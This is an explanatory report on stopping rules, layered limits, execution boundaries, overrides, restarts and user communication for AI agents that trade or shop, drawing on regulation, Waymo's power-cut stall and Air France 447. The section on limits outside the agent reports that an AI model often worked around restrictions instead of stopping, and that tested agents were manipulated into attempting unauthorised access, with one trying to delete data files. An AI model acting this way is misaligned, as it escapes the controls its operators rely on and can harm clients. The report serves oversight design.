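One compromise is to prepare responses without trying to predict causes. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of a group of firms and technology companies that advises British regulators proposed this that year. They suggested identifying the type of failure, the signals that reveal it, the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and a control, chosen beforehand, to contain it. For a payments agent, one type of failure might be repeated payments. The signal would be two payments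 of the same amount to the same person within a minute, the evidence would be the two requests in the log, and the control would be a block on further payments to that person. The operator wouldn't need to know whether a software fault, a fraudster or a confused user caused the repetition.

People can also exploit a rule once they know it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to avoid the report, a crime called structuring. A seller who knows that a shopping agent needs approval above $100 could charge $99 for an item and $30 for delivery. An attacker might also trigger a stop on purpose. If an agent pauses when two price feeds disagree, corrupting one feed can hold up its trades.

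Secrecy is a poor defence, because a rule that thousands of clients can read will soon reach sellers and attackers. A better defence is to write the rule so that exploiting it gains little, for instance by counting delivery charges and adding up orders from the same seller. Capping the length of a halt limits what an attacker can achieve with a false alarm. As with exchange circuit breakers, a short pause also gives clients less reason to rush to trade before it starts.

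### A rule for an agent that rebalances portfolios

A complete halting rule has eight parts: the quantity it measures, the threshold, the time window, the scope, the action, the maximum length of the halt, the restart condition and the person in charge. Betterment's critics in 2016 asked for two of these, the threshold and the maximum length.

Here is a rule for an agent that rebalances a portfolio of ETFs. The figures are illustrative, and an operator would have to test them on its own trades.

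| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | The bid-ask spread of each fund the agent is about to trade, read once a minute, and the fund's price on two independent feeds |
| Threshold | A spread more than five times its usual width at that time of day, or prices that differ by more than 1% |
| Time window | Three of the last five readings |
| Scope | Automatic rebalancing trades in that fund, and the trades paired with them. Sales that the client has ordered continue once the agent has told the client the spread |
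| Action | Send no new orders for these trades and cancel unfilled ones. Sell nothing to reduce risk |
| Maximum length | The close of trading that day. The person in charge can renew the hold each morning, up to three trading days in all. After that, the agent asks the client |
| Restart condition | A spread less than twice its usual width, and prices within 0.2% of each other, for ten readings in a row |
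| Person in charge | The head of trading on duty, or a named deputy |

If a $100 fund usually has a four-cent spread, the agent stops when the spread passes 20 cents and restarts when it falls below eight. The restart threshold is lower because, with a single threshold of 20 cents, a spread that moved between 19 and 21 cents would repeatedly stop and start the agent.

The time window reduces false alarms. If 1% of ordinary readings exceed the threshold by chance, an agent that takes 360 readings a day and stops at any one of them would stop between three and four times a day. Requiring three high readings out of five would reduce chance stops to less than one a year, although the true figure would be higher because wide spreads tend to come in runs. Requiring five out of five would reduce false alarms further, but it might miss a market like Treasuries on 13 March 2020, when the spread kept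 returning briefly to normal.

The scope includes paired trades because a rebalancing usually sells one fund to buy another. An agent that stopped only the purchase would leave the client holding cash. The scope is harder to apply when an operator combines orders. Betterment, for example, combines its clients' orders for the same fund into one order, which it sends during scheduled windows throughout the day. An operator that works this way has to separate routine trades from urgent ones before combining them, or a hold will stop every client's trades.

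A fall in the market does not trigger this rule. If shares drop 8% while spreads stay narrow and the feeds agree, the agent rebalances as usual by buying shares. Some clients would hate that and can ask for a different rule, but the operator should discuss it with them when markets are calm.

### A rule for an agent that makes purchases

An agent that buys household goods rarely has a spread to watch, and its user will probably care more about unwanted orders than about paying a few cents extra.

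| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | The full cost of each order with delivery, the total the agent has committed to spend, and the price the user last paid for the same item |
| Threshold | An order above $100, a total above $150, or a price more than 30% above the last one |
| Time window | Any 24 hours for the total. The other limits apply to each order |
| Scope | The order that exceeds a limit, or every new order if the total does. Essentials that the user has listed, such as medicines, have a separate allowance |
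| Action | Do not place the order. Show the user the item, its full cost and the limit it exceeds. Do not split the order or try another card |
| Maximum length | 48 hours. Then the agent drops the order and tells the user |
| Restart condition | The user approves the order, or earlier spending drops out of the 24-hour total. An approval covers that order only and does not raise any limit |
| Person in charge | The account holder. A second adult can stop the agent but cannot raise its limits |

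The total covers any 24-hour period, because a limit that resets at midnight would let the agent spend $150 at 11:59 p.m. and another $150 two minutes later.

Most of this rule doesn't require the agent to recognise abnormal conditions. A spending limit works even if the agent has completely misunderstood the situation, which is its main advantage over a detector. The price check is the exception. If a storm doubles the price of bottled water, the agent will stop to ask just when the user most needs the water and may be unable to answer. The list of essentials is meant to prevent this, but it only works if the user thought to include water before the storm.

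The FSB's draft contains similar controls for agents that handle customers' money. It suggests requiring approval from one or two people for transactions above a certain value, and recording everything the agent does. It also suggests keeping agents away from payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. That would be safe, but a shopping agent could then only recommend purchases. For small purchases, a limit that other software enforces seems a better compromise.

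### Limits in layers

No single limit catches every fault. Suppose a company runs 10,000 of these shopping agents, which normally spend about $7,500 an hour between them. It could set four limits:

| Limit | Amount | A fault that this limit catches first |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | $100 an order | An agent mistakes a $120 case of wine for a single bottle |
| Per day | $150 in any 24 hours | An agent stuck in a loop keeps ordering $9 toothpaste, and stops after 16 orders |
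| Per agent | $1,000 before the user has to review its purchases | An agent buys $40 of unneeded goods every day, and stops after 25 days |
| Whole fleet | $40,000 an hour | A faulty update makes every agent order an unwanted $20 item, and the fleet stops after at most 2,000 orders |

In the last case, no agent comes near its own limits, yet without a fleet limit the mistake would cost $200,000. But a fleet limit also stops agents that are working properly, so the company should set it well above the level of the busiest ordinary hour. A limit of $8,000, for example, would stop the fleet unnecessarily every December.

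European trading firms already have to use something like the per-agent limit. Under the EU's detailed rules on algorithmic trading, a firm sets how many times a strategy can repeat before the system switches itself off. The system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The limit is on repetitions, so it works even if each trade looks reasonable and nobody has worked out what is wrong.

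### Why some limits must sit outside the agent

An agent that enforces its own limits may fail to do so when the agent itself is faulty, as Knight Capital's router did. An agent built on a language model may also understand a limit and look for a way around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping, and the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

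Written instructions are not enough on their own. Explicit instructions to quit helped most, but not all, of the models that Bonagiri and colleagues tested. Outsiders can also get an agent to ignore its instructions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer tested its own agents. Testers could manipulate them into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

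A stronger arrangement separates the decision from the power to carry it out. Members of the consortium that advises British regulators discussed these "execution boundaries", which the Bank of England describes as controls between a model's probabilistic reasoning and the system's deterministic actions. In the shopping agent, the model could write a request that names the seller, the item and the full cost. A small separate program would hold the card details, which the model would never receive. The program would add the cost to the running total and pay only if the result was within the limits, whatever argument the model made for the purchase.

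A separate program protects very little if the agent can edit the file that contains the limits, or open a second account with a new card. The program also needs its own source for anything it checks. If it relies on the agent's report that an order costs $90, it won't catch a misread price. The program itself can fail, so the bank or card issuer should enforce a further limit on its own systems.

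Large banks are building controls of this kind. In its response to the FSB's consultation, JPMorgan Chase lists enforcement while agents run, circuit breakers, human override and points at which agents must refer riskier actions to someone else. The list omits how tight the limits are and how often agents reach them, which would be better evidence.

### Who may lift a stop

Restarting an agent should require more authority than stopping it. Anyone on duty should be able to stop a faulty agent, since a few minutes of hesitation can do far more harm than a needless pause. Lifting a stop or raising a limit needs more care, because the person doing it may be under pressure from waiting clients, and may have built the system and be sure it works. The FSB's draft recommends that the people who monitor a system after launch not be the ones who designed it.

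The economics of commitment supports allowing overrides but attaching a penalty to them. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann modelled a government that appoints an independent central banker and incurs a penalty if it overrules the banker. The penalty deters the government from doing so in ordinary times. In an extreme situation, the government would overrule the banker despite the penalty, so the banker gives way first. This keeps most of the benefit of a promise while allowing exceptions when following it would be disastrous.

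An agent's operator can be required to get a second signature and give a written reason before lifting a hold. If that takes staff time worth $200, the operator won't bother to lift a hold that is costing clients $50, but will lift one that is costing them $20,000. The process must not involve a long wait, or the override will come too late to help.

The EU's rules for trading firms let a firm send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers have to check the order and a designated person has to authorise it, so the trader who wants it sent can't simply switch off the control.

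Clients should also be able to override some stops, depending on the reason for the stop. A client who knows that the spread is wide and still wants to sell should be able to lift the hold on her own order. She shouldn't be able to lift a stop that the operator imposed because the software is sending duplicate orders, since she can't judge whether the fault has gone. In that case, the operator should give her another way to sell, such as a telephone line to a person.

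Having a person approve every request is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a reviewer who gets 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks, and will probably start to approve them by habit. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. The FSB's draft describes meaningful oversight as giving people the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It also advises firms to look for reviewers who approve everything, and for those who overrule an agent so often that something must be wrong with the agent.

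Operators can easily measure how often reviewers approve requests and how often staff lift pauses. If a reviewer has approved 2,000 requests in a row, the operator can insert a few that should fail and check whether the reviewer rejects them. If staff lift nine out of ten pauses within minutes, the threshold for pausing is probably too low.

### Legal duties to be able to stop

Existing law mostly covers firms that trade securities, and it is narrower than the phrase "kill switch" suggests.

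The American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, has applied since 2011 to brokers and dealers that send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, or that let customers do so through them. Before orders go out, the broker's safeguards must block any that would exceed a credit or capital limit the broker set in advance, any whose price or size looks wrong, and any that seem to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, so a customer's software can't change them. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the safeguards comply with the rule.

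The rule does not require a single switch that turns everything off, and it does not apply to an investment adviser merely because the adviser uses software. When an adviser's agent trades through a broker, it is subject to these limits, but the broker sets them to protect itself and the market. They may be far too loose to protect one household. An agent that wrongly sold a client's entire $50,000 portfolio might not come close to any of them.

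In the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading to have "kill functionality" since January 2018. This means a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, because otherwise it could only cancel everything.

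Algorithmic trading here means trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. Software that only passes orders to a venue does not count. A European robo-adviser whose software chooses when to trade could therefore fall under the rule, depending on how it is licensed and who places its orders. The duty applies only to orders that have not yet gone through.

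The SEC staff's 2017 guidance on robo-advisers suggests that registered advisers disclose any circumstances in which they might override the algorithm that manages clients' accounts, for instance by halting trading or taking other temporary defensive measures. It doesn't require advisers to be able to stop. Staff guidance has no legal force of its own, but advisers also have a fiduciary duty, which is binding, and one that paused trading without having told clients it might do so would have trouble showing that it had dealt fairly with them.

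Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state, meaning the condition in which it does least harm. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output.

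But the Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out most agents that trade or shop, such as those that manage a portfolio or buy groceries. In finance, it covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, and those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses until December 2027 at the latest.

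### Guidance on agents in 2026

Regulators have begun to issue guidance. The FSB (2026) called its June draft a "menu" of 12 sound practices and invited comments until 22 July. The draft counts a kill switch as a form of human oversight and defines it to include both a complete shutdown and a gradual handover from acting alone to working under human control. A gradual handover is sensible for an agent halfway through a task, but under this definition a firm could claim to have a kill switch without being able to cut the agent off at once.

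The final guidance, published on 15 October, is stricter about agents. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager can tell an employee to use common sense in abnormal markets and expect roughly the right response, but an agent that may have to halt needs the threshold, scope and restart condition in writing.

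The practices remain voluntary, as DIGIT notes, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. The FSB asks for triggers without fixing their values. This is probably right, because a limit that suits a pension fund would make no sense for a grocery order. But a firm can then follow the guidance and still set a threshold so high that its agents never reach it.

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, warns American brokers that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended to give. It suggests that brokers consider where to involve a person, how to track what agents do, and what limits to place on them. The report creates no new legal duties, but brokers' duty to supervise their business still applies when they use an agent.

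Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also relies largely on existing rules. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Rathi (2026), said that accountability for regulated activities must remain clear as agents start to make transactions. He expected to need detailed rules in some areas but thought that traditional rule-making would no longer work in others. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from firms' tests. Such examples can change faster than legislation, but a client whose agent failed to stop would find it harder to base a claim on them than on a rule.

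## What a stopped agent does with unfinished work, and how it restarts

A halting rule can stop an agent halfway through a job. A portfolio agent may have sold one fund but not yet bought the other, and a payments agent may have a rent transfer due in an hour. The operator therefore has to choose the safe state in which the agent will do the least harm.

The safe state for a stopped agent depends on its task. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft, recommended automatic shutdown where that is simple and cheap. But nobody can shut down an aircraft in flight, so a pilot or a computer has to keep it stable. An agent that rebalances a portfolio can usually just stop, because a client can hold slightly too many shares for a day without much harm. If the portfolio uses borrowed money, stopping is riskier, and the agent or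 a person may need to keep managing it.

### Cancel, complete or hand over

An agent should normally cancel its open orders when it stops. Suppose it leaves an order to buy a fund at $95 while the fund trades at $100. If bad news then cuts the fund's value to $85, the client will probably buy at $95 as the price falls, because the stopped agent can't withdraw the order.

Cancelling can also add risk, since some orders protect the client. Many exchanges offer cancel-on-disconnect, which cancels a trader's open orders if the connection fails. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, recommends keeping this optional so that traders can decide whether it helps them. The Toronto Stock Exchange's version, described in its *Cancel on Disconnect*, leaves in place orders for the closing auction and orders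 meant to last beyond the day. A contributor to *Behavior on Abnormal Disconnect*, a discussion on a trading technology forum, would also keep stop-loss orders. Such orders sold funds at very low prices in August 2015, so the client should decide when placing one whether it stays active if the agent stops.

If the agent's own software is faulty, someone else should cancel its orders. FIA wants exchanges to give firms a separate channel for seeing and cancelling their orders. Whoever uses it has to check the result, because an order may go through just before the cancellation arrives.

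A sale without its matching purchase is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent has sold $10,000 of a share fund to buy a bond fund priced at $100 a share. The spread on the bond fund has just widened from four cents to 50, which adds $23 to the cost of buying now. Waiting leaves the client in cash, and if the bond fund moves by 0.3% that afternoon, the client gains or loses $30. A short wait is reasonable. But if the agent still has to buy a share fund that could easily move by 2%, many clients would pay the extra $23 to avoid a $200 swing in either direction.

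The agent can avoid most of this problem by pairing each small sale with a purchase of the same size. If it sells $1,000 and then buys $1,000, ten times over, a stop never leaves more than $1,000 unmatched. If the agent itself is faulty, it shouldn't complete anything, and a person should make any missing purchase.

When an agent stops, the client's loan remains, and the broker can still sell the shares that secure it. The agent should stop borrowing but keep permission to repay, just as some kill switches described by FIA block orders that increase risk but allow those that reduce it. This works only if the agent's records are correct. If it has recorded 500 shares but the client owns 300, selling 500 to repay the loan could leave the client owing 200 shares. Separate software should therefore compare the agent's records with the broker's before any sale, and a person should take over immediately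 if the records differ.

Scheduled withdrawals should normally go ahead. For a client who takes out $2,000 a month for rent, selling at a 50-cent spread costs $5, probably far less than a late fee. If the payments are faulty, for example because the agent is sending each one twice, the operator should block them and have a person make the ones that are due.

The FCA's *Business continuity arrangements* requires British trading firms to plan alternative ways to manage outstanding orders and positions. Knight Capital needed such a plan in 2012 because it still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its router stopped.

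### The San Francisco power cut

Stopping to ask for help can fail when many driverless cars do it at once, as happened to Waymo's taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city and darkened its traffic lights. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm its choice and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that the answers were delayed, and the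 waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If 1,500 cars asked for help at the same moment and each question took a minute to answer, 70 workers would need about 21 minutes to answer them all, even if no car in any other city needed help. The real requests came over a longer period, but the delays are hard to estimate because Waymo, like six other companies, refused to disclose how often its cars get help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

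The delays may also have made one another worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith noticed that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. Answering a car at the back of such a jam doesn't help until the car in front moves. Smith speculated that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo later told the city that it had created a way to rank problems by priority, which suggests he was at least partly right.

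KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline for first responders. According to the SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Crews had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The two are hard to separate, because the cars were programmed to ask for help and too few people were available to answer. Waymo has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also revised its emergency procedures, trained its hotline staff further and said it had improved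 staffing for major incidents. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not tell the city how many staff it had added or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

The cars also stopped in the wrong place. Smith distinguishes between pausing in a lane of moving traffic and reaching a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over. According to Markey's office, several companies design their cars to pull over if they can't reach a remote worker in time, though this assumes the car can do so without help. During the power cut, Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

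An agent that stops to ask a question needs a similar fallback. For example, a trading agent could cancel its order if nobody answers within ten minutes. Its operator should also test what happens if every agent asks in the same minute, because testing one agent at a time would have missed the problem with Waymo's checks.

A safe state can also get worse with time. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A paused trading agent can similarly run out of the cash it keeps for withdrawals or the spare collateral behind a loan.

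Waymo now seems to stop earlier when it has a warning. On 18 November 2026, it paused its San Francisco service only after several cars had got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it paused the service at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Pausing early means losing some rides, but it leaves the cars parked and out of the way. A trading agent can likewise finish or cancel its paired trades the evening before a referendum, but it can't do this before an event it doesn't expect.

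### When a kill switch stops too much

In February 2026, some members of the AI consortium that advises British regulators asked whether kill switches could disrupt critical functions. Their hypothetical example, recorded in the Bank of England's minutes, was a switch that shuts off a system but also impedes payments across the financial system. The minutes don't name these members, and their views are not the Bank's policy. Their objection is sound, because stopping a system can do more harm when the system does more useful work.

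A household could face a smaller version of this problem if one agent manages its savings, pays the rent and orders medicines, because a single switch would stop all three. A separate switch for each job would let the household stop the trading while the rent payments and medicine orders continue. FIA similarly recommends that trading firms be able to shut off individual systems, and that exchanges warn users what a kill switch will do before they activate it.

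The client still needs a master switch, because some faults affect everything and there may be no time to work out which jobs are safe. Essential payments should therefore be able to go through without the agent. A standing order at the bank, for instance, would still pay the rent.

### Handing control to a person

Many plans for abnormal conditions end with a person taking over. Bainbridge explained in 1983 why this often goes badly. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who gets little practice at the work. When the automation fails, something is usually wrong with the process as well, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

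An operator who takes over suddenly also has to act without a sense of what is going on. In plants that people ran by hand, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Asking people to keep watch all the time doesn't solve the problem, because when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person can't attend to it for more than about half an hour.

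Air France flight 447 crashed after a failed handover from the autopilot to the pilots. The plane was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when its airspeed readings stopped agreeing, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure speed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots to fly by hand while the captain was resting. According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds.

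The copilot at the controls raised the nose, and within a minute the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. It stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The aircraft's computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. The messages that did appear listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and replaced one another quickly. The pilots noticed that they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure written for that failure. They had never practised that procedure or flying by hand at high altitude.

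The BEA also blamed training, the design of the warnings and poor coordination between the pilots, so the handover was only part of the cause. A client taking over from a trading agent usually has hours instead of seconds, which makes the job much easier. Bainbridge thought people could take over if the process could be left alone for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. Most rebalancing can be left alone that long, but a hedge or a loan in a falling market may need attention sooner. If a client might have to take over one of these within minutes, the agent should have reduced the position beforehand.

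### What the person needs to know

The person taking over needs to know why the agent stopped, what it has already done and what will happen next. For a rebalancing that stopped halfway, the handover might look like this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason for stopping | Two price feeds for the bond fund have differed by more than 1% since 10:40 |
| Completed work | The agent sold $10,000 of the share fund at 10:38, and the broker's records confirm it |
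| Unfinished work | The agent has not bought the bond fund. The $10,000 is in cash, and there are no open orders |
| What is uncertain | Which price feed is right |
| Next deadline | A $2,000 rent withdrawal tomorrow, which other cash in the account covers |
| If nobody responds | The money stays in cash, and the rent withdrawal goes ahead |
| Who has control | The client. The agent will not trade until the client hands control back |

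Flight 447's pilots never got the information in the first row. The last row matters because two people, or a person and a program, can act at the same time without knowing it. The BEA found that one copilot took the controls and the other took them back, both without announcing it, and that both later moved their sticks at once. If a client and an agent both tried to finish the rebalancing, they would buy the bond fund twice.

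Remote helpers can also make mistakes when they see only part of a situation. According to Markey's office, accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. An agent should therefore keep running its own checks after a person answers. If the client approves a purchase at a price that one feed shows is impossible, the agent should question the approval once before going ahead.

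### When to resume

The portfolio rule in the previous section has separate thresholds for stopping and restarting, so that the agent doesn't keep doing one and then the other. That would waste money on half-finished trades and could mislead the people watching.

On Flight 447, the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times. The autopilot stayed off until somebody pressed a button, but the bars returned by themselves whenever their inputs looked valid. The BEA thought their return made them more believable and might have influenced the pilot, and it questioned whether they should return automatically.

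When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings that the stall warning relied on as invalid, and the warning went silent although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. On at least two occasions, the pilot seems to have reacted by raising the nose. Similarly, a trading agent that can't get a price must not treat the missing price as a normal reading and resume.

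The agent also needs a minimum calm period before it restarts. Suppose a market is so unsettled that each one-minute reading of the spread has an even chance of falling below the restart threshold. An agent that restarts after three low readings in a row will wait 14 minutes on average. If it needs ten in a row, the average wait is 2,046 minutes, or more than five trading days. Once the market has recovered, the stricter rule delays the restart by only seven more minutes. Real spreads tend to stay low or high for several readings at a time, so requiring ten readings protects the client less than in this example, but still much more than requiring three.

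Whether a restart should be automatic depends on why the agent stopped. After a wide spread or a lost connection, software can judge whether conditions have recovered. The Toronto Stock Exchange, for example, unblocks a disconnected trader automatically after a brief period. After a fault in the agent itself, a person should confirm the repair, since quiet markets don't show that the software works. Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* describes a futures exchange's switch that users can reset only by contacting the exchange's trading desk. But the block also lapses when the exchange's system restarts for the next trading segment, so a faulty program could start sending orders again without anyone's approval. An operator should make sure that its own stops remain in force after a system restart.

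### Releasing the queue

Orders build up during a pause, and releasing them together can move the price against the clients who waited. Suppose 300 clients each want to sell 100 shares of a fund, 30,000 in total. When the agent resumes, these are the best offers from buyers:

| Buyers' price | Shares wanted |
|---|---|
| $99.98 | 5,000 |
| $99.90 | 5,000 |
| $99.70 | 10,000 |
| $99.40 | 10,000 |

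If the operator sells everything at once, the average price is $99.68. That is 30 cents a share below the best buy offer, or $9,000 in total. If each client's order goes out separately, the first clients get $99.98 a share and the last get $99.40, a difference of $58 on 100 shares between people who may have waited equally long. The sale also uses up all the buy offers in the table. If the next buyer offers $99.00 while sellers ask $100.02, the spread is $1.02, and unless new buyers arrive within a few minutes, the agent will have triggered its own pause rule.

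A staged return costs less because it gives new buyers time to arrive. The operator could sell 5,000 shares every ten minutes. If buyers' best offer drops two cents with each batch, the average price is $99.93 and the total cost is $1,500 instead of $9,000. The sale takes 50 minutes, and a steady 0.5% fall in the market over that time would cancel the saving. A rise is about as likely, so most clients should accept the wait, but anyone with a deadline should go first. The operator can give the others the same average price, so that nobody loses by being in the last batch.

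The first batch should be even smaller, perhaps 500 shares, to test the market. If those shares sell well below the quoted price, the market hasn't recovered and the operator can stop again at little cost. Exchanges largely avoid this problem by holding reopening auctions, but an agent's operator has to sell at whatever prices it finds. A small operator in a very liquid fund may not need to sell in stages. If buyers want 200,000 shares at $99.98, it can sell the whole queue at once.

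### Instructions that are out of date

Some of the queued orders will no longer make sense. Suppose a $100,000 portfolio with a 60% target for shares had drifted to 64%, so the agent queued a sale of $4,000 of shares. During the pause, shares fall by 10% and bonds don't move. The portfolio is now worth $93,600, with 61.5% in shares, and selling only $1,440 of shares would return it to its target. The old order would take shares down to 57.3%. If the agent tolerates three percentage points of drift, it shouldn't trade at all. The agent should therefore discard its own queued orders and calculate new ones from the broker's current records.

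The agent can't recalculate a client's order in this way, because the client's reason for placing it may be unknown. A client who asked to sell at $100 may not want to sell at $92, or may already have sold a similar fund elsewhere. The agent should ask the client again if the price has moved by more than, say, 2%, or if the order is from an earlier day. Asking about every order would be safer in principle, but it would annoy clients who still want the same trade and could leave the operator's staff with more questions than they can answer.

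The client may not reply, so the operator should agree a default with her when she places the order. An urgent sale should still go ahead, but an order to buy a fund because it looked cheap should expire. She can place it again if she still wants it.

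## Telling users about a pause without causing panic

During a pause, the operator has to decide what to tell clients whose orders are waiting. A notice lets them plan, but it may also make them fear being locked out, and people who fear that tend to rush. They have even more reason to rush if they expect others to do the same.

### How a bank run starts

Banks make long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that a healthy bank can therefore fail just because its depositors expect a run. If too many people withdraw at once, the bank has to end its investments early, at a loss. It pays people in the order they arrive, so those at the back of the line may get nothing.

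*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives an example in which 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank invests the $100 in projects that eventually double in value but return only the original sum if ended early. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share whatever is left. If only the 25 people who need their money early withdraw it, the bank pays them $32. The remaining $68 grows to $136, so the other 75 people get about $1.81 each, more than the $1.28 they would have received by withdrawing early.

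Now suppose 60 people withdraw early. The bank pays out $76.80, the remaining $23.20 grows to $46.40, and the 40 people who waited get only $1.16 each. Once more than 56 people withdraw early, those who wait get less than those who withdraw. Anyone who expects that many withdrawals should withdraw too, even if he doesn't need the money and thinks the bank has invested well.

Expectations must change a lot for withdrawals to rise from 25 to 56, so a run usually requires a signal that nearly everybody sees. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. Even readers who know the story is wrong may withdraw, because they expect others to act on it. A notice that reaches every client at once could have a similar effect.

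In this model, a bank can prevent a run by promising to stop paying after 25 withdrawals. The other depositors then know that $68 will stay invested, so they have no reason to rush, and the bank never has to turn anyone away. But a real bank doesn't know how many people will need their money. If 35 do and it stops at 25, ten people can't get money they need. Anyone who fears being one of those ten has a reason to come early, so the threat of a stop can also help cause a run.

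### The gates on money market funds

American regulators tried a similar threat on money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and which companies and households use much like bank accounts. In 2008, investors had rushed to withdraw money from "prime" funds, which lend mainly to companies and banks. The SEC responded in 2014 with a rule that took effect in October 2016. If a prime fund's weekly liquid assets (those that turn into cash within a week) fell below 30% of its total assets, it could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days (a "gate"), charge a fee of up to 2% on them, or both. Each fund had to publish this percentage on its website every day.

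The SEC voted three to two for a rule on gates and fees, which it intended to provide a "cooling off" period in a panic. Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to withdraw as a gate became more likely.

*Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the pandemic struck, investors withdrew $96 billion from prime funds for institutions in the two weeks from 9 March 2020, about 30% of the money in them. Investors withdrew money faster from funds with a smaller share of weekly liquid assets. If a fund's share was 6.5 percentage points lower, its daily withdrawals were higher by about 0.9% of its assets, roughly a third of the average daily withdrawal. In the month before, the same difference had no measurable effect. During the two weeks of heavy withdrawals, the effect was a third larger for funds with shares below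 40%, which were closest to the threshold, than for funds with shares above 50%.

There is good evidence that the 30% threshold for gates influenced which funds investors left in 2020, beyond any concern that the funds were short of cash. Funds also published the share of their assets that turned into cash within a day, which had nothing to do with gates, and withdrawals did not respond to it. In 2008, before gates existed, withdrawals hardly depended on weekly liquid assets and did not speed up near 30%.

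It is much weaker evidence about how large the run would have been without gates. Institutional prime funds also lost about 30% of their assets in around two weeks in 2008. The two crises had different causes, so the gates may well have made the 2020 run worse, as Li and colleagues conclude, but it is hard to say by how much.

No fund imposed a gate or a fee in March 2020. Only one fell below 30%, and it kept losing investors and later closed. The mere possibility of a gate seems to have made people leave. It also led managers to hold on to liquid assets they could have used to pay investors, because they were trying to stay above 30%. The run ended when the Federal Reserve began lending banks money to buy the funds' assets, which made it easier for the funds to pay departing investors.

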